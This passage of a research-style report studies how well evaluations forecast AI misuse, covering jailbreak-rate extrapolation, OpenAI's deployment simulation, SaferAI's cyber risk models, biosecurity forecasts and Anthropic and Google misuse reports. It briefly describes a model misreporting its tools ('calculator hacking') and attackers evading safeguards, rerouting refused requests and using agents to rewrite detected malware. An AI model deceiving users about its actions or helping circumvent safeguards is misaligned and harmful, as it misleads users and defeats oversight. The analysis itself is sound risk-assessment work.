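where c and d are constants that they estimate from the sample. In practice this means that if we write p as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so it should be 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would get a harmful response about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as anything in the first 1,000.

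Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and they compared forecasts from small samples with the true values in larger ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% of their forecasts of the worst request were that close. The typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the others missed by a wide margin. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests.

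These results help estimate a risk that would otherwise go unseen, but they come from favourable conditions. For most of the tests, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any useful answer. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and the imagined attackers did not adapt. A real attacker who finds a request that works 2% of the time can send it repeatedly, and after 100 attempts the chance of at least one harmful response is about 87%.

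### Rates before and after release

OpenAI has compared predicted rates of bad behaviour with the rates seen after release, much as researchers check the calibration of risk scores. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

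Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that caused problems in the past, was right 54% of the time. Most of the method's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction, mainly because the simulation ran the model differently from the live product. With a perfect copy of the live conditions, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so how the model was run mattered more than the change in what users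 asked.

Williams and colleagues also compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall, so it failed Meehl and Rosen's standard that a test must beat the base rate. It did better where a forecast is most useful, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were not strictly made before release, because the researchers fixed them after a post-launch update to the method, though before looking at the outcomes.

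This is the best evidence so far that developers can forecast a model's behaviour in a new deployment, but it concerns ordinary users. The main study left out business accounts and software that connects to the model directly, and it measured bad replies rather than harm. Its sample can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

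They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias this introduces. Other researchers are trying to make a model produce its rare responses more often, for example by training a copy on the few examples that turn up. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares such methods, partly on mild behaviours such as swearing or switching language. An example found this way shows what a failure would look like, but evaluators still have to work out how often the original model would produce it.

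## Turning evaluation results into estimates of harm

Even an exact forecast of how often a model will give dangerous replies leaves open how much harm people will do with them. That depends on how many people try, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Risk modellers multiply the four together:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

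A dangerous-capability evaluation bears most directly on the chance of success. A model may also change the other factors, for instance by attracting people who would not have tried without it, but an evaluation score is only indirect evidence of such changes.

### When one factor is uncertain by ten

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 criminal gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $30 million a year. A model that doubled the chance of success would raise the expected harm to $60 million. Suppose also that analysts know the number of gangs only to within a factor of ten, and the other three figures to within a factor of two.

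| Uncertain factor | Range | Expected harm with the other factors at their middle values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of gangs | 10 to 100 | $10m to $100m |
| Attempts per gang | 14 to 28 | $21m to $42m |
| Chance of success | 3.5% to 7% | $21m to $42m |
| Harm per success | $0.7m to $1.4m | $21m to $42m |

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the number of gangs. When factors multiply, their errors add on a logarithmic scale, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is √(1² + 3 × 0.3²), or about 1.13 powers of ten, so the total is uncertain by a factor of about 13. An evaluation that measured the chance of success exactly would reduce that only to 12, while an exact count of the gangs would reduce it to just over 3. Any other factor that was uncertain by a factor of ten would contribute just as much, because every factor enters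 the product in the same way.

The ratio of harm with a model to harm without it is a safer estimate than the total harm. If a model doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, it doubles the harm whether there are 10 gangs or 100. Similarly, Static-99R's slope held in populations where its rates did not. A developer may need only the ratio to compare two models, but needs the total to decide whether a release is safe enough.

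### A baseline for one kind of ransomware

The research group SaferAI has made estimates of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) works through one baseline in detail, for attackers who get no useful help from AI. These attackers are ten-person gangs that exploit software flaws to break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

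Their estimate of the number of gangs starts from a guess that 700 affiliates rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Some of the percentages come from industry surveys, and others are assumptions.

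The overall chance of success, 6.4%, is the product of the chances at nine steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator privileges and spreading through the network. Each step has a chance of about 50% to 90% if the previous one succeeded. Small gains compound, so a model that multiplied each step's chance by 1.1 would multiply the overall chance by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4.

With 200 attempts per gang per year and $0.8 million of harm per success, the baseline is

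10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues check this against known payments. Their figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all ransomware affiliates earned at that rate, they would collect about $600 million a year, compared with one industry estimate of $813 million in actual payments in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms are only a fifth of the harm in the model. This check does not test the rest, which is the victims' cost of recovery.

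### Asking experts about the hardest task a model solves

Modellers then need to know how the baseline changes when attackers have an AI model of a given ability. Nobody has measured this directly, so SaferAI asks experts to translate benchmark results into probabilities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues piloted the method in a two-hour online workshop and published the results in March 2025 as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

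The researchers chose one step of an attack on a large American company, the creation and deployment of malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that a criminal group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and took the experts through them in order. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They read about the puzzle, made a first estimate, discussed it with their group for five minutes, and revised it. The researchers then averaged the answers and fitted a curve through them to convert benchmark results into probabilities of success.

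The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve even the hardest puzzles, the estimate was 40% to 65%. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed widely about the hardest puzzle. The final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group, and both were 38% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. The second thought that real malware development involves messy, connected problems that isolated puzzles do not capture, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

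Only five experts' answers remained after some experts left early and the researchers excluded two who misread the question. Because the members of each group had talked to one another, the five answers are closer to two independent opinions. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles would not help, because the experts disagreed about what solving them means for a real attack. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

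### The nine cyber models

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into steps.
3. Estimate the baseline without AI from incident reports and surveys, and have an expert review it.
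4. Match each factor to the benchmark whose tasks most resemble it.
5. Ask experts for a lowest, highest and best estimate of each factor at several levels of benchmark performance, and for their confidence in the range. Let them discuss the answers and revise them.
6. Have a computer draw a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiply the values, and repeat this many times with experts chosen at random. The results form a distribution of the total harm.

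The experts assume that a model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at the harder ones, which real models do not do. On BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, the leading system solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, so the modellers treated the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. This is a reasonable compromise, but it meant that the experts estimated the danger of a model with different abilities from the real one.

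Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware one above, and only nine of the 43 experts SaferAI invited took part. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. Where both made estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total harm was much larger than the simulated experts', in places more than ten times as large. Results for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore be too low.

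In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for espionage by leading state hackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off the long upper tail of a distribution lowers its average even if its most likely value does not change.

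For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers produce these totals:

| Attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best available in October 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1,749m |
| Able to solve all the benchmark tasks | $30m | $196m | $2,910m |

The $102 million baseline is a simple product, while the most likely value in the first row, $103 million, is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. The two are therefore not comparable, even though they are close. Comparing the rows is more informative. Going from the AI of 2025 to AI that solves everything in the benchmarks nearly doubles the most likely harm, but the range within each row is about 100-fold or more, and about 200-fold in the first. The chance of success is the most uncertain of the main factors in this case, at 0.4% to 15%, so better evaluations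 could considerably narrow the range of the total.

All these estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the model and that defenders do not respond with their own AI, so they may overstate the harm where safeguards or defences work. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and the comparison with human experts supports this advice.

### Forecasting an epidemic directly

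Forecasters can also estimate the final probability directly, without estimating the separate factors. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, first assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability, and then assuming that governments and companies had taken precautions.

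| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

If an epidemic of this size has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the expected number of deaths is at least 300 a year, and if the chance is 1.5%, it is at least 1,500.

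The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a summary of the study. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' 1.5% forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists, but it still can't be treated as their current estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks an event is at least five years away, and has to imagine that it has already happened, will probably also imagine faster progress in everything else. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore reflect that imagined progress rather than the test score.

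A later survey by the same institute supports this doubt. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts collected from 77 people after o3 had passed the threshold. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition of the outcome was a little broader and also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is loose because the respondents were not all the same kinds of people as before. But if experts had thought the score itself raised the risk fivefold, the later estimate should have been at least somewhat higher.

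The median also doesn't show how widely the 77 disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times as high, at 1% or more.

### Testing the forecasters on the novice trial

Nobody can yet check the epidemic forecasts, but the main purpose of the later survey was to forecast the results of the Active Site trial, which researchers could check within months. In the trial, novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Before the results came out, the forecasters estimated what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

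| Median forecast | Without models | With models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between theirs and the virologists'.

The 12% forecast for people without models could have been right, since a group of 76 with that true success rate would still have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The 27% forecast for people with models was much worse. It implied about 21 successes among the 77 people, and only four succeeded. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off for both groups, possibly because people who find a technique routine forget how hard it is for a beginner. There were so few virologists that the difference between them and the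 other forecasters could be partly chance.

Experts underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a written test, then overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a decision-maker can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts are generally too alarmed or generally too complacent.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The result had surprised most of them, but this modest change is defensible because the trial covered only beginners using the models of mid-2025. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

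The forecasters' median estimate of the epidemic risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would therefore roughly double the risk. One possible reading, based on the four factors, is that a share w of the risk comes from novices whose only obstacle is laboratory skill, and that the uplift affects nobody else. The total risk is then multiplied by 1 + 4w, and a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that w is about a third. The rest would come from trained people, whose success the trial does not measure, and from accidents, which the survey also counted. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the calculation shows why a large uplift for novices need not produce an equally large rise in risk.

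### The objection that capability is not risk

Critics of cyber evaluations think these tests provide too little evidence about whether attackers will want to use a model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and supplies part of the evidence about frequency. Adoption also depends on whether a tool saves attackers money, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, and on whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in new attackers.

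In phishing, for example, a test of how fluently models write emails may overstate the threat. Models write fluent emails cheaply, but writing the email may never have been what limited scammers. Some research even suggests that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a benchmark that rewards convincing emails measures the wrong skill.

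Lukošiūtė and Swanda also applied their approach to AI chatbots as assistants to hackers. They wrote 100 realistic technical questions, phrased without obvious malice, and put them to three leading models of 2024. The models agreed to help at least 90% of the time and answered correctly between 33% and 55% of the time. Despite these results, the researchers judged the risk to be moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques, did not allow attacks on a much larger scale, and was of little use to complete novices.

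The objection is right about benchmarks, and SaferAI's modellers accept it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda both took part in SaferAI's pilot workshop on malware, and Swanda co-authored the nine cyber models. The dispute is about what to do next. A verdict of "moderate" depends on unstated guesses about how many attackers will adopt a tool and what they will gain. In the nine models, these guesses appear as a number of gangs and a number of attempts, so a critic can say which one is wrong and by how much. In the ransomware workshop, for example, some experts argued that the main barrier to new gangs is not technical, since one ransomware maker had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its affiliates. Such an argument can change the estimated number of gangs without affecting the rest of the model.

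The modellers add that numerical forecasts can be checked against outcomes more easily than verbal ratings such as "high". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not move, its makers know they have to revise it. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the modellers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cyber security expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one expert, and a planted error is easier to catch than a plausible figure that is wrong.

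Explicit guesses are better than hidden ones, but they improve only if evidence can contradict them. A range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion fits almost any outcome, and the ransomware scenario is so specific that no agency publishes losses for it.

### What validation would need

Nuclear engineers also multiply the probabilities of separate steps, and they can check many of those probabilities because components fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach has limited use for AI. It requires analysts to specify the possible failures in advance, which is hard for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate risks with "state of the art" methods, but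 Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on which methods qualify. They also list validation as an unsolved problem. Murray co-wrote the paper, so this is partly the modellers' own assessment.

Cyberattacks are common enough that forecasts of the harm they cause can be validated. Modellers would have to define their scenarios to match the categories that police forces, insurers or security companies use to count losses. They would then have to publish enough forecasts, before the outcomes were known, to check whether about 90% of the results fell within their 90% ranges. The forecasts should also beat a simple rule, such as expecting the same losses as last year. To check each factor separately, researchers would need records of both failed and successful attacks, which criminals and victims are reluctant to publish. They would also need to know whether the attackers used AI.

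Without that last piece of information, other changes could easily hide the effect of AI. In an industry survey that Murray and colleagues cite, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year. If AI had doubled the number of successful attacks over the same period, the total paid would have stayed the same.

There is far less data for checking estimates of biological harm than estimates of cyber harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can consult decades of incident data, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. Thirty years without a large human-caused epidemic would rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 10%. It could not show whether the annual risk is 1.5%, which means about one such epidemic every 67 years, or 0.3%, which means about one every 333 years.

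Researchers can still test the earlier steps that lead to an epidemic, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the novice trial. Similar trials with trained biologists and newer models would replace some guesses about the chance of success with measurements. They would not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic or how often they would try. The 15 people who predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18% before they saw those results, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. Their skill at forecasting a laboratory trial is only weak evidence that their lower figure is more accurate.

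## Recorded misuse as a test of the forecasts

Checking a forecast of a rare epidemic could take centuries, but people already misuse AI models for hacking, fraud and propaganda, and the companies that run the models see some of this misuse. Their records of it are the closest thing AI evaluators have to the criminal records that researchers used to validate Static-99R. Before researchers use these records to validate an evaluation, they have to decide which outcome the evaluation is supposed to predict.

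### Possible, useful and actual misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful task even once, which red-teamers usually test. Performance is how well the system does the task, including how cheaply and reliably, and whether it improves on the methods bad actors already have. Observed use is whether people use the system for that task in the real world, which investigators learn from company monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

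Benchmarks and trials with novices or experts provide evidence about performance, but they can't show what use actually occurs outside the tests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explicitly excludes actual harm from what it measures.

Observed use can mean several outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to help them break into a company. The model gives useful help to 300 of them, 30 of those get in, and 10 of the 30 would have failed without it. The base rate among the people who asked is 100%, 30%, 3% or 1%, depending on which group researchers count as misuse. The last group matters most for deciding whether to release the model, but to count it researchers would have to know whether each successful attacker would have got in without the model.

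ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. If he is right, we can no longer conclude that a model makes attackers more dangerous just because they use it.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (covertly training another model on Claude's answers). The users, who included suspected state hackers, spyware vendors and lone activists, used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reports no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos classes, except in one distillation case.

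Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these cases, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical. But they do show that the amount of use can be only weakly related to the harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone read them. Anthropic put this operation in the second of six categories on a scale of public reach. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category because a radio station broadcast its material every day. The difference came mainly from how the material was distributed, which no test of the model could have measured.

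Some misuse needs no dangerous capability. Over two weeks in April 2026, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, and almost any recent model could have followed them.

### The five biology cases

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

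| Research | Claude's part in it | Effect of the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering the spread and immune evasion of chikungunya virus, at a military institute | Edited later research papers and reports | Blocked the grant proposal |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing for several weeks | According to Anthropic, confined the work to its weakest models |
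| Immune-evasion genes in the group of viruses that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a method for optimising them | Helped develop both | Hardly interfered |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Hardly interfered |

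The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The chikungunya proposal came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised the origin of its traffic. Its developers later changed it to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The smallpox-related application came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

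Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. The same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers, and the company says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The number of recorded outcomes depends on how an outcome is defined. Anthropic has confirmed no attempts to make a weapon, but there are at least five cases of potentially dangerous research by people who evaded access controls.

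Outsiders cannot check even that smaller claim, because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, countries and some of the biological agents. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who made the same complaint. Anthropic says that naming the scientists could expose them to harm, which is a good reason, but an independent body could examine the evidence confidentially. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks read the report before its release and called the examples "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but reviewing a report is a weaker check than examining the accounts behind it.

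The cases also differ from the threat that Anthropic had mainly prepared for. Its evaluations had placed older models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices trying to reproduce known weapons. The people it found were trained, and some were working on new molecules. A trial with novices provides little evidence of how much a model can help such people.

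Novices may still be trying. Safeguards designed to stop them may have worked, and their failed attempts are less likely to be chosen as notable cases. Anthropic also looked where it expected to find state scientists. In one search, it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The bird flu case seems to support the older evaluations. The researcher used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical, as one would expect from its tests of those models. But the company knew the test results when it made this judgement, so it was not an independent check. Outside experts could grade such exchanges without knowing which model produced them. Anthropic's claim that safeguards pushed the researcher towards weak models is also uncertain, because price or a reseller's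 limited selection of models could have had the same effect.

### 832 banned accounts

The sample for cyber misuse is larger. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scored each account from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. Claude grades the user's technical skill.

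The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Unlike Static-99R ratings, these ratings have not been checked against what the users did later. They summarise what investigators already know or suspect about an account. The size of the rise also depends on the cut-off. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations is enough to produce it.

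Better detection could produce the same change even if the users stayed the same. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in each half-year, 400 of them at medium or high risk. In the first half, the company documents 15% of these 400 and 20% of the other 600. Its sample contains 60 and 120 accounts, so a third of it is medium or high risk. The company then improves its detection of serious attacks and, in the second half, documents 38% of the 400 and still 20% of the 600. The sample now contains 152 and 120 accounts, so 56% of it is medium or high risk.

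Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a change in what people asked for. Requests to find accounts inside a network, which usually come after a break-in, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This is some evidence of a real shift, but a detector that had become better at recognising activity inside networks would produce the same pattern. They don't report how many people tried to misuse Claude in total, and the 832 accounts are only the banned ones that investigators could describe in enough detail.

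Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 560 of them (67%) developed malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. In the September report, by contrast, AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations. Progress may explain part of the difference, since the September cases are mostly later, but part of it must come from Anthropic's decision to publish the most striking cases.

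### Google's November 2026 report

Anthropic mainly sees what people do with Claude. Google has a wider view, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims, whichever tools the attackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, draws partly on those investigations.

Its most important finding is a system called exploit_agent, which Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes. When a software maker announces a security fix, the system compares the old code with the new to find the flaw, writes an attack and launches it at organisations that have not yet installed the fix. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involved. The operator's server also held data stolen from victims.

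In September, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The two reports show when Google learned of the practice, which may have begun earlier. Investigators found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and a more careful operator could have run a similar system undetected for months.

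Google also counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The count does not show how many of the attackers used AI, or how many would have succeeded without it, so the increase may not be the outcome that cyber evaluations predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that incident reports are rarely enough to attribute such trends to AI with confidence.

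### Earlier cyber evaluations and later attacks

The evaluations were right about the general direction. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites results from Britain's AI Security Institute in which success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years. Over a similar period, attackers went from asking for advice and code to letting models carry out parts of an attack. However, any two rising trends will appear to agree. A better test would be whether the evaluations predicted which attackers would adopt the models, when, and for what.

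The forecasts gave little warning of when misuse would occur. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company's tests had shown cyber capability doubling in six months, but the company was still struck by how quickly attackers used such abilities on a large scale. It had detected the espionage campaign by mid-September 2025, so it recognised the change at about the same time as the attackers were exploiting it.

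The forecasts about who would benefit were less accurate. SaferAI's simulated experts predicted that the AI systems of October 2025 would hinder leading state hackers. In 2026 Anthropic found a group, apparently Russian state hackers, that had built AI into every stage of its work. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, and when security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The group used newer models than the forecast assumed, and nobody knows how it would have done without them. Still, skilled hackers probably wouldn't reorganise their work around tools that slowed them down.

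Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the models of 2024 a moderate risk to cyber security, partly because the models sped up familiar techniques without allowing attacks on a much larger scale. The techniques are still mostly familiar. Anthropic's cases involve stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems, and Google describes a similar pattern. But the scale has changed. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. In August, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, attackers used language models to compile target lists and test known flaws, and hit hundreds of organisations that ran the same print-management software. The earlier judgement was reasonable for models that answered questions, but became outdated when models began to carry out the work of an attack.

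The attackers' own software accounted for much of the danger in the 2025 espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. The attackers had built a system in which Claude carried out one step after another and humans made only the main decisions. Anyone can now download similar frameworks.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) cites research that criticises capability tests for ignoring cost and scale, and the recorded attacks also support that criticism. Evaluators could measure the money and human time an agent needs for each successful break-in on a practice network. This measure would probably predict adoption better than the hardest puzzle the agent can solve.

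### Misuse that nobody records

Some attackers use models that no company monitors. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find targets and launch attacks. Anthropic would not see such a campaign, however good its detection systems were. If attackers with the most to hide run open-weight models on their own machines, company records will overrepresent the less careful ones.

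Companies also miss misuse on their own services, as the police miss unreported crimes. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, and the platform behind the chikungunya proposal used one to hide its users' requests. Anthropic discovered the radio operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators.

Comparisons between companies are unreliable for a related reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a high count may reflect good monitoring. Comparing counts would also make a company that published nothing look safest. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of public reports about failures and attacks involving AI agents, has the same problem. Its compilers say that their counts depend on who publishes,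 that people seldom report safeguards that worked, and that the figures cannot be used to estimate how common incidents are.

### Why the strongest models are absent

Anthropic suggests that safeguards explain why it found almost no misuse of its strongest models. The best evidence is that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to distill Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. But distillation requires an enormous number of answers, while a spy may need only a few, so safeguards that stop distillation may not stop spying.

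Access probably matters too, since the general public cannot use Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. At least one criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none of them worked. This suggests that some attackers want the strongest models, though many may find an older one good enough for stealing passwords.

Fable is publicly available, but Anthropic launched it only in 2026, partway through the period, so the absence of cases may mean little. If misuse was equally common on every model and Fable handled 5% of the traffic, the chance that 40 cases chosen without regard to the model would include none on Fable is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If Fable handled 20% of the traffic, the chance would be about 0.01%. Anthropic has not published the traffic figures needed to distinguish these possibilities.

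The remaining possibility is that people are misusing the strongest models without being caught. Skilled attackers may prefer those models and also be better at making each request look innocent. Records of blocked requests would help explain why little misuse of Fable has been recorded. Anthropic should see many attempts that fail on Fable and then continue on weaker models if safeguards are the main reason, but few attempts if attackers have no need for Fable.

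### Safeguards that prevent the predicted outcome

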